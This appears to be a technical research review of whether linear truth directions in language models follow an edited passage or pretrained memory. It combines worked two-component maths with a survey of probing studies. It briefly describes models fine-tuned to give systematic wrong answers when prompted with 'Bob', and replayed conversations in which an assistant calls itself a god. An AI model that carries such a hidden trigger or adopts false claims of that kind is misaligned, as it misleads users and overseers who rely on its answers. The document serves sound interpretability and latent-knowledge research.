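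For edited passages, clustering need not remove the passage component. In the two-component model, the activations of the two members of a pair are a shared part plus or minus half of s·a + m·b. Averaging them leaves only the shared part, so the clusters might reflect the topic or length of the passage but not s or m. If the passage supports "Yes" in half of the pairs in every cluster, s·a averages to zero within each cluster, and subtracting the cluster average leaves the passage component intact. The same holds for the memory component if it is balanced too. Dividing by the standard deviations can change the relative sizes of the components when one lies mostly in a few coordinates, but this step uses no information about which component comes from the passage.

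The clustering algorithm could more easily group items by the random words or Alice's sentence because each had only two versions. Edited passages name a different person, place or date in almost every item, and the text they share gives no equally obvious way to group the items where "Yes" is the passage's answer.

The averages could still contain that information. *Cluster-norm* notes that the method assumes each pair's average contains no information about knowledge, and that this seemed to hold in practice but needs more investigation. The assumption is doubtful for a question about a passage, because the model reads both the entry and the question about Dickens before it reaches "Yes" or "No". If it represents at that point that the entry supports the claim, both members of the pair share this information, and averaging will keep it.

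Clusters might then separate the questions that the passage supports from those that it doesn't. Suppose the passage supports "Yes" in a fraction f of one cluster and 1 − f of the other, and memory is balanced within both. As with badly ordered pairs, subtraction leaves only 4f(1 − f) of the passage component's variance. At f = 0.9, that variance falls from 9 to 3.24, below the 4 from memory, so the first principal component switches from the passage to the pretrained fact. With these lengths, this happens once f passes about 0.87.

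Clusters that separated the questions by the pretrained answer would instead remove the memory component and leave the passage component, so this result does not prove that clustering removes a distraction and reveals what the model knows. In a set made up entirely of conflict items, s and m are exact opposites, so clusters that separated either one perfectly would remove both. Anyone who uses the method on edited passages should therefore check how often the passage and memory each support "Yes" within a cluster before comparing the two sources.

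## Why a transferred direction can go either way

The experimenter fits the direction on consistent items, such as "Did Jane Austen write *Pride and Prejudice*?" asked after the unedited entry, then applies the same vector to the edited entry. This sets the direction's sign before anyone scores a conflict item. Mass means also become informative, because the passage and the facts give the same labels on consistent items.

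Because the passage and the pretrained answer agree on consistent items, a direction that tracks either one, or most blends of the two, will classify those items correctly. We therefore cannot tell from the training data which of these directions a method has found. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, describe the same problem in models that they fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could track either the right answer or the model's upcoming output, because the two coincide there, which they call an "underspecification". In their transfer tests, they also fix the sign on Alice's prompts, so Bob's labels are not used in the fitting.

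### The score on conflict items

In the two-component model, each pair difference is s·a + m·b plus noise, with a for the passage and b for memory. Fitted on consistent items, PCA finds the line along a + b, and mass means find the same line. On a conflict question where the passage supports "Yes", the average difference is a − b, and its product with the fitted direction is

(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

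The transferred direction follows the passage if a is longer than b and the pretrained fact if b is longer, whatever the angle between them. Consistent items show only the sum of a and b, which isn't enough to determine which is longer.

With a = (3, 0), b = (0, 2) and noise of variance 1, the direction scaled to unit length gives an average score of √13 (3.61) on consistent questions and 5/√13 (1.39) on conflict questions. Its accuracy on consistent questions is 99.98%, and its passage rate, the share of conflict questions on which it favours the passage answer, is about 92%. Comparing both candidates' scores on each item would raise the passage rate to about 97.5% if the noise in the two questions is independent. If the lengths of a and b were swapped, accuracy on consistent questions would be the same, but the passage rate would fall to 8%.

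Unlike a direction fitted on conflict items alone, a transferred direction gives some idea of how evenly matched the components are. When a has length 3 and b's length goes from 2.9 to 3.1, the transferred direction's passage rate only falls from 56% to 44%, while the fitted direction's rate jumps from one extreme to the other.

Research on negated sentences uses almost the same model. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, approximate the activation of a statement as

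μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction that reverses under negation. If τ instead records what the passage supports, and p records whether the item is consistent, then τ·p is the pretrained label and the last two terms become s·a and m·b. With only affirmative statements, one can estimate the sum t_G + t_P but not the two vectors separately. Bürger and colleagues use this to explain why classifiers trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

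Marks and Tegmark proposed a similar explanation, in which a feature agrees with truth in one dataset and opposes it in another. In LLaMA-13B, the vector from false to true statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the one for their negations. The vectors for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. If one vector in each pair is truth plus the competing feature and the other is truth minus it, right angles mean that the two components have about the same length, while opposite vectors mean that the competing feature is much longer. So the balance between the two can vary widely within one model, at least for negations and comparisons.

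Marks and Tegmark's remedy is more diverse training data. Here that would mean adding conflict items, and the experimenter would again have to choose whether to label them by the passage or by the facts. With equal numbers of consistent and conflict items, the mass-mean direction is a if the labels follow the passage and b if they follow the facts.

### Changing only the training data

Closed-book items have no passage, so the pair difference is m·b plus noise and the fitted direction is b. Items about invented entities have no pretrained answer, so the fitted direction is a. The table shows the results of applying these directions to the same test items.

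| Training items | Fitted direction | Consistent questions, correct | Conflict questions, passage answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | b = (0, 2) | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Consistent | a + b = (3, 2) | 99.98% | 92% |
| Invented entities | a = (3, 0) | 99.9% | 99.9% |

All three directions would look like good truth directions on consistent items. But on conflict questions, the closed-book direction favours the pretrained answer about 98% of the time, while the direction from invented entities almost never does. The language model and the test passages are the same in every row, so a claim that "the truth direction follows the passage" means little unless it names the training items.

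This clear split depends on a and b being at right angles. Suppose instead that they point the same way, with a = (3, 0) and b = (2, 0). The model then uses one direction for both "the passage supports this" and "this matches the pretrained fact", and fitting on any training set finds that direction. On a conflict question the average score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the direction picks the passage answer about 84% of the time, even if it was fitted without any passages.

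The next table gives the passage rate on conflict questions for three angles, with lengths of 3 and 2 throughout.

| Training items | Right angles | About 53° apart | Same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 2% | 42% | 84% |
| Consistent | 92% | 87% | 84% |
| Invented entities | 99.9% | 96% | 84% |

If φ is the angle between the components, the closed-book direction's average score on conflict questions is |a| cos φ − |b|. With these lengths, it favours the passage when φ is below about 48°. Fitting a direction closed-book to keep passages from influencing it may therefore still produce one that follows them. Schouten and colleagues found that probes trained without premises still responded to premises, though less than probes trained with them. That result would be consistent with partly overlapping components.

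### Why CCS starts can disagree

CCS can return a different vector from each random start. Consistent items constrain these vectors well along a + b but poorly perpendicular to it, where the training pairs differ only by noise. Conflict items differ along a − b, which has a component of length 1.39 along a + b and one of length 3.33 perpendicular to it. A small change in a vector's direction that barely affects results on consistent items can therefore determine the result on conflict items.

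| Probe direction | Consistent questions, correct | Conflict questions, passage answer |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2), parallel to a + b | 99.98% | 92% |
| (5, −1), tilted 45° towards the passage | 99.5% | 99.96% |
| (1, 5), tilted 45° towards memory | 99.5% | 8% |

The two tilted probes give the same answer on about 99% of consistent questions but on fewer than 10% of conflict questions. Scaled to the same length, they have the same expected CCS loss on consistent questions, so keeping the start with the lowest loss would choose between them by chance. A tilt of only 23° towards memory would lower the passage rate to 50% but leave accuracy on consistent questions at 99.96%.

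The untilted probe has a lower loss than a tilted probe of the same length, but a tilted probe about 1.4 times as long can match that loss. Whether training removes the tilt depends on how long training runs and how strongly it penalises long vectors. In 4,096 dimensions a probe can also tilt in many more ways, and 600 training pairs leave most of them unconstrained.

It isn't clear how much real CCS runs differ in this way. Schouten and Bloem showed that the confidence term pulls CCS towards the directions of greatest variance, which should pull different starts towards a + b on consistent items. Reruns of CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J from different starts gave fairly similar directions, but the experimenter counted a cosine similarity of 0.4, an angle of 66°, as already quite high. Much of that angle may lie in dimensions that affect neither component. *Comparing Optimization Targets for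 Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) found that other loss functions could match CCS's accuracy without producing similar directions, so accuracy alone doesn't show that two probes use the same direction. However, Mallen and colleagues' CCS and PCA probes rarely switched to tracking the model's output on Bob's prompts.

An experimenter can check for this problem by comparing every pair of starts and reporting how often they agree on consistent items and on conflict items. High agreement on consistent items and low agreement on conflict items would suggest this kind of tilt. Scaling the starts to unit length, fixing their signs on consistent items, and then averaging them may help. The tilts in the table cancel exactly, since (5, −1) + (1, 5) = (6, 4), which is parallel to a + b, but real tilts may not be so symmetrical.

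### When the components change under conflict

The most doubtful assumption is that a and b keep their size when they disagree. A model might give a passage less weight once it contradicts a familiar fact, or the passage might suppress the memory. If the passage component halves on conflict items, the passage rate of the direction a + b falls from 92% to 56%. If it shrinks to a third, the rate falls to 39%, so the direction favours the pretrained answer. If the memory component instead shrinks to a quarter, the rate rises to 99%. None of these changes would affect the results on consistent items.

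Models' answers suggest that the sizes do vary, although they measure the components only indirectly. Jeripity Venkata contrasts two earlier results. In one, models kept the pretrained answer 47% of the time after entity substitution, while in the other, they followed a fluent passage written to support the wrong answer 96% of the time. He attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, strengthened the contextual evidence for questions from NQ-Swap, and the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies that matched only the passage rose from 49.4% to 73.5%. At the original strength, that share was 45.8% for easy questions and 64.2% for hard ones.

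The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contexts persuade models less when the fact changes over time or is in dispute, and that this predicts persuasion better than the fact's popularity does. The lengths of a and b are therefore probably averages over different kinds of items. Suppose the passage component always has length 3, while the memory component has length 1 for obscure books and 4 for famous ones, with equal numbers of each. Mass means fitted on consistent items give the direction (3, 2.5). It favours the passage on about 68% of conflict questions overall, but on 95% of those about obscure books and 40% of those about famous ones.

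The components could also change direction. Zhang and Lin, cited by Lou and colleagues, argue that models may resolve conflicts by turning the activation rather than shrinking part of it. If b kept its length but turned 45° towards a on conflict items, the passage rate of a + b would fall to about 70%.

It is also possible that the model settles the conflict before it reaches "Yes" or "No". The activations would then contain one verdict rather than two competing components, and every training set would return the same direction. The passage rate would be roughly the share of questions on which the verdict matched the passage. Two components on one line can produce the same rate, but with different scores. If their lengths are 3 and 2, scores average 5 on consistent questions and 1 on conflict questions. With a settled verdict, conflict scores would be as large in magnitude as consistent ones,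 positive where the verdict matched the passage and negative where it matched memory. A histogram of the scores would help to tell these cases apart.

The passage component can include other features, such as whether the entry contains the candidate's name, unless the wrong candidates also come from the passage. The rates above also hold only if there is enough training data to find each direction exactly. With 600 pairs and unit noise in all 4,096 coordinates, mass means would favour the passage on about 87% of conflict questions instead of 92%.

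### Estimating the two components

If a and b keep their size, consistent and conflict items are enough to separate them. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) fits one truth direction on affirmative statements and one on negated statements, then takes their sum and difference. The same step works here because, with passage labels, the mass means are a + b on consistent items and a − b on conflict items, so half their sum is a and half their difference is b. For unequal numbers of items, Bürger and colleagues' least-squares method estimates a and b by fitting both terms at once. If only 10% of the items are in conflict, the estimates have about 2.8 times the variance of those from an equal mix of the same total size.

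This calculation assumes that the sizes of the two components don't change, so it cannot test whether they do. Closed-book items have no passage, so they measure the pretrained-fact component alone, and invented-entity items have no pretrained fact, so they measure the passage component alone. The simplest approach is to keep the transferred direction w fixed and average its score differences on each kind of item, with signs set by the labels.

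| Items | What the average estimates | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | w · b | 1.11 |
| Invented entities | w · a | 2.50 |
| Consistent | w · a + w · b | 3.61 |
| Conflict, passage labels | w · a − w · b | 1.39 |

The averages in the first two rows predict those in the other two. With unit noise and 400 questions, each average has a standard error of 0.05, so even modest departures from the predictions would be detectable. If the consistent average is well below 3.61, the components don't simply add. If it matches the prediction but the conflict average doesn't, something changes when the sources disagree.

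Conflict questions about Dickens and Austen cannot show which component has changed, because a conflict average of 2.22 could mean either that the memory component has shrunk to a quarter of its size or that the passage component has grown by a third. Asking about Thomas Egerton after the same edited entry separates these explanations. He is a wrong answer according to both the passage and memory, so his average score is −w · a − w · b, which would be −2.77 if the memory component had shrunk and −4.44 if the passage component had grown. This assumes that both components are as negative for Egerton as they are for other wrong answers. The mean subtraction should use only the balanced Dickens and Austen questions, since "No" is always right for Egerton.

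Calculating the angle between a and b requires the full vectors, and noise inflates their estimated lengths. The mass-mean estimate of b from 600 closed-book pairs has an expected squared length of 4 + 4096/600, or about 10.8, instead of 4. The corresponding figure for a is 15.8 instead of 9. These inflated lengths make the angle look too large, so two components on exactly the same line would appear about 63° apart. The experimenter can correct this by splitting each set of items in half, estimating the vector separately from each half, and using the dot product of the two estimates as the squared length. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out of the product.

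## Experiments that carry a truth direction into a changed context

Nobody seems to have fitted a CCS, PCA or mass-mean direction on entity-substituted passages, or carried one over to them, and then scored it against both the passage's answer and the pretrained one. Suitable passages are easy to get. NQ-Swap has passages with substituted entities, and ConflictQA, from Xie and colleagues, has passages that contradict what a model remembers. A paper on another subject could still include a relevant result in its appendix. In the closest published experiments, researchers denied a premise, replayed a conversation, or added a passage and refitted the direction.

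One study, by Lou and colleagues, does use the right passages. It builds four prompts from each NQ-Swap question: the question alone, the question after its original passage, the question after the substituted passage, and the question after an irrelevant passage, which is the original passage of the next question in the dataset. Lou and colleagues average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract one average from another, for instance original minus substituted. The mass-mean method does the same subtraction, but between true and false statements instead of kinds of context. Every prompt stops at "Answer:", before any candidate appears, so the resulting vector has no true and false ends by which to rank Dickens and Austen. It is a steering direction, added to the activations to change the model's answers.

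Appending "Yes" and "No" questions to the same four prompts would give closed-book, consistent, conflict and irrelevant-passage items, so the missing test would take little extra work on this dataset.

### Denying a true premise

Schouten and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the transferred case. Half of their data comes from EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions with the facts that support each answer. One question asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt gives premises such as "December is during the winter for New York" and labels each one correct or incorrect. It ends with a hypothesis stating that the answer "June" (or "December", in another version) is correct or incorrect.

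They fitted directions in two settings, one with no premises and one with true premises declared correct. The first corresponds to closed-book items and the second to consistent ones. They then tested each direction on hypotheses preceded by affirmed premises, denied premises, unrelated premises, random character strings, or nothing.

On Llama-2-7B, a mass-mean direction fitted without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.71 after a supporting premise, 0.49 with no premise and 0.31 after a contradicting one. These averages don't establish that the direction follows the text, because a direction that tracked only memory would put the answers in the same order. The premises are all true, so they support the right answer, December, and contradict the wrong one, June. The 0.49 average pools right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how far apart they were without a premise.

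The text conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining only when the prompt denies the true premises. The next table gives average probabilities for Llama-2-7B at the layer where each probe was most accurate. They come from an earlier preprint of the 2025 conference paper, which keeps the same two settings and the same error scores.

| Direction | Fitted with premises? | Right answer, premises affirmed | Wrong answer, premises affirmed | Right answer, premises denied | Wrong answer, premises denied |
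|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass means | No | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Mass means | Yes | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| CCS | No | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| CCS | Yes | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The model's own output | – | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

When mass means were fitted on true premises, the right answer led by 0.70 if the prompt affirmed those premises and by 0.03 if it denied them. For CCS, the lead fell from 0.71 to 0.12. These directions therefore depend heavily on what the text asserts, because a direction that tracked only what the model had learned would have kept its lead. Directions fitted without any premises also depend heavily on the text, although they separated the answers less to begin with.

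However, the wrong answer never overtook the right one on average. This may be because of the model's memory or because the denial was weak. A prompt that denies December is in winter removes a reason to answer "December" but doesn't state that the answer is June, whereas the edited entry explicitly names Dickens. The experiment therefore shows that text can cancel most of a truth direction's preference for the right answer, but not that text can reverse it.

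Llama-2-13B kept more of the lead, which fell from 0.69 to 0.16 with mass means fitted on true premises. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* offers a possible reason. When that study fitted probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, AUROC exceeded 0.5, a low bar, on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A model whose truth direction fails on statements containing "not" may also handle "is incorrect" badly, which could explain some of the near-even scores in the table.

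### Two opposed error scores

Schouten and colleagues also measure two kinds of error for each hypothesis, since it isn't obvious how a false assertion should affect a truth score. If the score depends on what the text asserts, denying a supporting premise should not make the hypothesis more likely than it was with no premise. If the score instead depends on the model's own assessment of the premise, labeling the premise correct or incorrect in the text should not change the score.

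Let p(h) be the probability of the hypothesis alone, and let p(h; q⁺) and p(h; q⁻) be its probabilities after the affirmed and denied premise. The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

and the two errors are

E3 = max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

E3 measures departures from accepting the text as true, and E4 measures departures from using the model's own assessment. If a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone and 0.70 after the affirmed premise, PE is 0.20.

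| Probability after the denied premise | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Between 0.50 and 0.70, the two errors add up to 1, and their relative sizes show which reading fits better. The last row is wrong under both readings, because denying a supporting premise should never help a hypothesis more than affirming that premise does.

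For the mass-mean direction fitted without premises, E3 averaged 0.20 and E4 averaged 1.28. With premises in the fitting data, the averages were 0.04 and 1.26. Both results are much closer to taking the text as given, even though the first direction was fitted on data that contained no premises.

The other half of the data, the statements about unseen pictures, gave a different result. After the description "Four children are playing in some water", the statement "The children are wet" should score high, and it should lose that support when the prompt calls the description incorrect. For mass means fitted with premises, supported statements averaged 0.86 after affirmed descriptions and 0.79 after denied ones. E3 was 0.76 and E4 was 0.33. The direction probably responded to the similarity between the description and the statement and was largely unaffected by the word "incorrect". These E3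 and E4 values would ordinarily mean that the score relied on the model's own assessment of the premise, but the model has no way to assess a description of a picture it can't see.

This matters for edited passages, where a low E4 could be mistaken for evidence that the truth direction follows the pretrained fact rather than the passage. Items about invented entities would reveal this mistake, because the model has no pretrained facts about them.

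Irrelevant text also moved the scores. For the mass-mean direction fitted without premises on Llama-2-7B, an unrelated premise changed the probability 79% as much as the relevant premise did, on average, and a premise of random characters changed it 68% as much. On the 13B model, the figures were 120% and 148%. Fitting with premises reduced these effects, to 61% and 51% on the 7B model, but they remained large. A test on edited passages therefore needs unrelated passages as a control.

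### A steadier version of CCS, and a chat-tuned model

CCS did not always converge well on these datasets, so Schouten and colleagues introduced a variant, Contrast Consistent Reflection (CCR). CCS looks for a boundary at the same distance from both members of a pair, while CCR also requires each member to be the other's mirror image in the boundary. For a unit vector θ, the mirror image of x⁻ is x⁻ − 2(θ · x⁻)θ, and CCR minimises the average squared distance between that point and x⁺.

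A vector at right angles to all the data, which gives every statement a probability of 0.5, is no longer an easy way out, because the reflection then leaves x⁻ where it was, still some distance from x⁺. Expanding the square shows what CCR rewards:

|x⁺ − x⁻|² + 4(θ · x⁺)(θ · x⁻)

The first term doesn't depend on θ, so CCR minimises the same product as the difference form of Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem. Like that method, it is biased toward large features.

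CCR was also no more accurate than CCS. At their best layers in Llama-2-7B, CCR reached 63% on the science questions without premises and CCS reached 71%. With premises, CCR reached 87% and CCS 91%.

On the picture statements, CCR fitted without premises on Llama-2-13B reached 78% accuracy at layer 16 but only 12% at layer 20, where the direction was reversed, with supported statements averaging 0.28 and contradicted ones 0.71. A plausible cause is that statements about an unseen picture, without a description, contain too little truth signal to fix the sign reliably. Fixing the sign on closed-book items about which the model has learned little could cause the same problem.

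To study the effect of chat training, they compared OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version, using science questions and directions fitted without premises. In the later layers, the tuned model leaned further towards E4 errors, so it mattered more whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when these conflict with its own evaluation. If so, results from a base model may understate how far a passage moves the truth score in chat models. But this comparison covers one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, and the trend could differ in others.

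They also tested whether the score of a premise affects the score of what follows. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they moved the activations of affirmed premises towards the false end of the direction. Hypotheses the premises supported then became less probable, by at most about 10 percentage points, and hypotheses they contradicted became more probable. So an earlier sentence's position along the direction partly determines a later one's.

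The edited entry could work in the same way. If the sentence "Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*" already scores towards the false end when the model reads it in the entry, it may give less support to the Dickens answer in the final question. An easy check is to score sentences inside the passage as well as the final question.

### When the model appears to have made the claim

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger conflicts than a denied premise, and the direction did reverse.

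They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a chat model, and wrote yes-or-no questions, half with the right answer "Yes" and half with "No". "Generic" questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and facts about the model itself. They read the activation at "Yes" or "No", as in the Yes/No format here, and fitted a logistic regression using labels. They then calculated a margin by subtracting the wrong answer's score from the right answer's score for each question and adding up the differences. A negative margin means the direction scores the wrong answers higher overall.

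The first experiment fitted the direction on questions with no earlier conversation. The model was then told that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer, and two questions with reversed answers were added. The margin on new questions turned negative, and the model's accuracy on generic questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the direction followed the expected answer rather than the fact.

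Lampinen and colleagues thought this suggested that their direction had captured which reply the prompt called for. To make the training data more diverse, they refitted the direction on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions, with answers labelled by the facts in both cases. The new direction separated right from wrong answers under both prompts.

It did not protect the direction against a different kind of conflict. They replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written, a published one about whether the model is conscious and another in which the assistant praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for questions on the conversation's topic ("Do you experience qualia?") went from positive at the start to negative by the end, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed in a similar way, as the following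 accuracies show.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

So a direction can still rank the answers by a later context even when it was fitted with fact labels, on questions without a passage and on one kind of conflict. The two-component model is consistent with this if the context and memory components overlap or if the conversation changes the memory component, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

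It also doesn't separate the truth score from the coming answer, because the two mostly moved together. The one exception came when they extended the chakras conversation with a final exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions partly recovered, but the margin on generic questions shrank, even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

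How much the margins changed depended heavily on how the false material entered the conversation. When the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the assistant wrote one, the margins hardly changed. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model under test, but still much less than after the conversations. In a staged argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations reflect the role the model is playing, and that its knowledge hasn't fundamentally changed.

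An edited encyclopaedia entry falls between these cases. The user supplies it, so the assistant hasn't committed to it, but nothing marks it as fiction. It's unclear whether the truth score would respond as it did to the story or as it did to the chakras. An experimenter could test this by presenting the same Dickens entry as a reference text, as the opening of a novel, and as something the assistant wrote earlier. Asking about an unrelated fact after each version would show whether any change is confined to the topic, as it was in the conversations, or affects every answer, as it did on opposite day.

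The appendix also tests CCS, an unsupervised method. The experimenters ran CCS 100 times at the middle layer and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly with no conversation in the context. After the conversations, these directions were often at or below chance on questions about the conversation's topic, like the supervised directions. But they also often fell below chance on generic questions, which the supervised directions still classified correctly.

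This second failure is more worrying for a conflict test, because a CCS direction can pass a strict accuracy check and then reverse on facts that nothing in the context disputes. If that happened with the edited entry, the reversal would look like evidence that the direction follows the passage. Unrelated questions would also reveal this mistake, so any test that uses CCS should include them.

Model size also matters, though the evidence is mixed. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion one changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts. By contrast, the larger of the two Llama-2 models kept more of the right answer's lead after a denied premise. The tasks differ too much to say which trend would hold for edited passages. Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day reversal, but it was too inaccurate on the consciousness questions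 for a repeat of the main experiment.

These are only a few conversations on unusual topics. Whether a language model has experiences is not a fact like who wrote a novel, and the model answered only 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly to begin with. A well-memorised fact might be less affected by the conversation.

### How far a passage turns the vector

*How Context Shapes Truth* has the most relevant passages apart from those in NQ-Swap. Its data include 1,244 ConflictQA items with a passage that contradicts the model's memory and 1,244 with a passage that agrees with it. The study computes a new truth vector for each context and measures the angle between the vectors, rather than carrying a fixed direction from one context to another.

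For each statement, the study instructs the model either to support or to refute it, with and without the passage. It records the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the first word of the reply, and keeps only statements on which the model followed all four instructions. The truth vector is the activation before the true reply minus the activation before the false one. With v_nc for the vector without context and v_c for the vector with it, the angle is

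θ = arccos(v_c · v_nc / (|v_c| |v_nc|))

The study averaged the angle between the two vectors over all statements in a dataset. In the early layers, the vectors were nearly at right angles. The angle shrank in the middle layers and was smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. Contradicting passages consistently produced larger angles than agreeing ones, and in three of the four models the angle for contradicting passages grew again in the late layers.

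Since any added text turns the vector, the study subtracts the angle produced by irrelevant text from the angle produced by the passage. It used five kinds of irrelevant text: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia paragraphs and passages from other items in the dataset. The table shows the range of differences across the five kinds, in degrees, at the last layer. A negative number means that the irrelevant text turned the vector more than the passage did.

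| Model | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 |

Contradicting passages turned the truth vector 22 degrees further than random characters did on Llama, and 2 degrees further on SmolLM. These figures are differences between two angles, so they don't give the angle itself. They show that a contradiction has an effect beyond that of extra text, at least in the two larger models, which is evidence against the idea that the pretrained fact alone shapes the vector.

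However, the angle doesn't determine which answer a fixed direction ranks higher. In an invented two-dimensional example, the vector from false to true is (0, 2) without a passage. A passage changes it to (2, 2) in one model and to (−2, 2) in another. The two new vectors have the same length, and each is 45 degrees from the old one. A fixed direction of (3, 2), which might come from consistent items, has a dot product of 10 with (2, 2), so it ranks the true answer higher in the first model. Its dot product with (−2, 2) is −2, so it ranks the false answer higher in the second.

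The angle alone shows whether the true answer still scores higher only if the fixed direction is the no-context vector itself. In that case, the true answer scores higher if the angle is below 90 degrees, and the order is reversed if it is above 90. But each vector here belongs to a single statement, while a truth direction has to work for many. Averaging the angles can also hide individual statements whose angles exceed 90 degrees. Noise inflates these angles, as it does the angle between a and b.

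The vectors may also describe preparation for a particular reply as much as truth. They come from activations at the end of the prompt, just after the instruction to support or refute the statement, and these activations produce the first word of the model's reply. According to the study, ConflictQA also targets the memories of larger models, so some of the passages may not contradict anything that these four models had learned. Still, the activations already collected could be used for a direct test, by fitting a single mass-mean direction on the items with agreeing passages and applying it unchanged to the items with contradicting ones.

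### Directions fitted on plain facts or truthful prompts

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* keeps the direction fixed. It uses labels to fit probes on simple affirmative and negated statements about topics such as animals, cities, chemical elements and inventors, then applies those probes to other kinds of text. The main model is Llama-3.1-8B, read at layer 12, where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group.

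The study tests the probes partly on questions that come without a passage. It takes 50 questions from each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and scores one right and one wrong answer to each. For TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scores 20 of the model's own answers per question. It also tests questions whose answers depend on a supplied text, and reports that the probes generalise effectively to these external sources of knowledge. *How Context Shapes Truth* summarises the same result as successful transfer to questions grounded in passages and to summaries.

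That result helps with part of the problem. If the model couldn't have answered the questions without the passages, then a direction fitted closed-book also tracks what a passage supports. In the two-component model, this would require the passage and memory components to overlap. If the model could already answer them, a direction that ignored the passages would do just as well. Splitting the passage-based questions by whether the model can answer them closed-book would distinguish these cases without requiring edited passages.

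The study proposes using such a probe to filter a model's answers, so that users see only the answers the probe scores as correct. Whether the probe follows the passage or the pretrained fact matters in practice for this use, as it does for anyone vetting a report.

Mallen and colleagues trained CCS and PCA probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The probes rarely switched to the wrong answers that the model gave for Bob. This seems at first to contradict the opposite-day experiment, in which the direction followed the reversed answers.

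The two experiments differ in where the wrong answer comes from. In the opposite-day experiment, it comes from the prompt, whose instruction and examples call for reversed answers. In the Bob experiment, it comes from a rule the model learned in fine-tuning, and the name "Bob" doesn't itself support any answer. The Bob experiment therefore shows that an unsupervised direction can track the correct answer when the output is wrong, but it doesn't test what happens when a text supports the wrong answer. The fine-tuned models had also learned to give both correct and wrong answers to the same questions. An ordinary model given an edited entry has had no such training, and its activations may separate the two answers less clearly.

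### The experiments compared

The table lists what each experiment fitted its directions on and what it then changed.

| Study | Fitting data | Truth labels | Kind of conflict | Bearing on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Prompts with no passage, the original, a substituted one or an irrelevant one | None; the groups are kinds of context | Entity substitution | Right passages, but the vector compares contexts and not candidate answers |
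| Schouten and colleagues | Science answers, with or without true premises | Yes for mass means and logistic regression; no for CCS and CCR | The prompt denies true premises | Text removes most of the right answer's lead but doesn't reverse it |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Generic yes-or-no questions, partly with reversed replies | Yes in the main tests; no for CCS | Conversations in which the assistant makes false claims | A fixed direction can reverse, though it moves much less after a story |
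| *How Context Shapes Truth* | Each statement separately, refitted for each context | Yes | Passages that contradict memory | Conflict turns the vector, but the angle doesn't identify the favoured answer |
| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Plain factual statements | Yes | A passage supplies the answer | Transfer works, but either source could explain it |
| Mallen and colleagues | Truthful prompts about Alice | Both kinds of method | The model outputs errors for Bob | CCS and PCA seldom follow the output, but no text supports the wrong answer |
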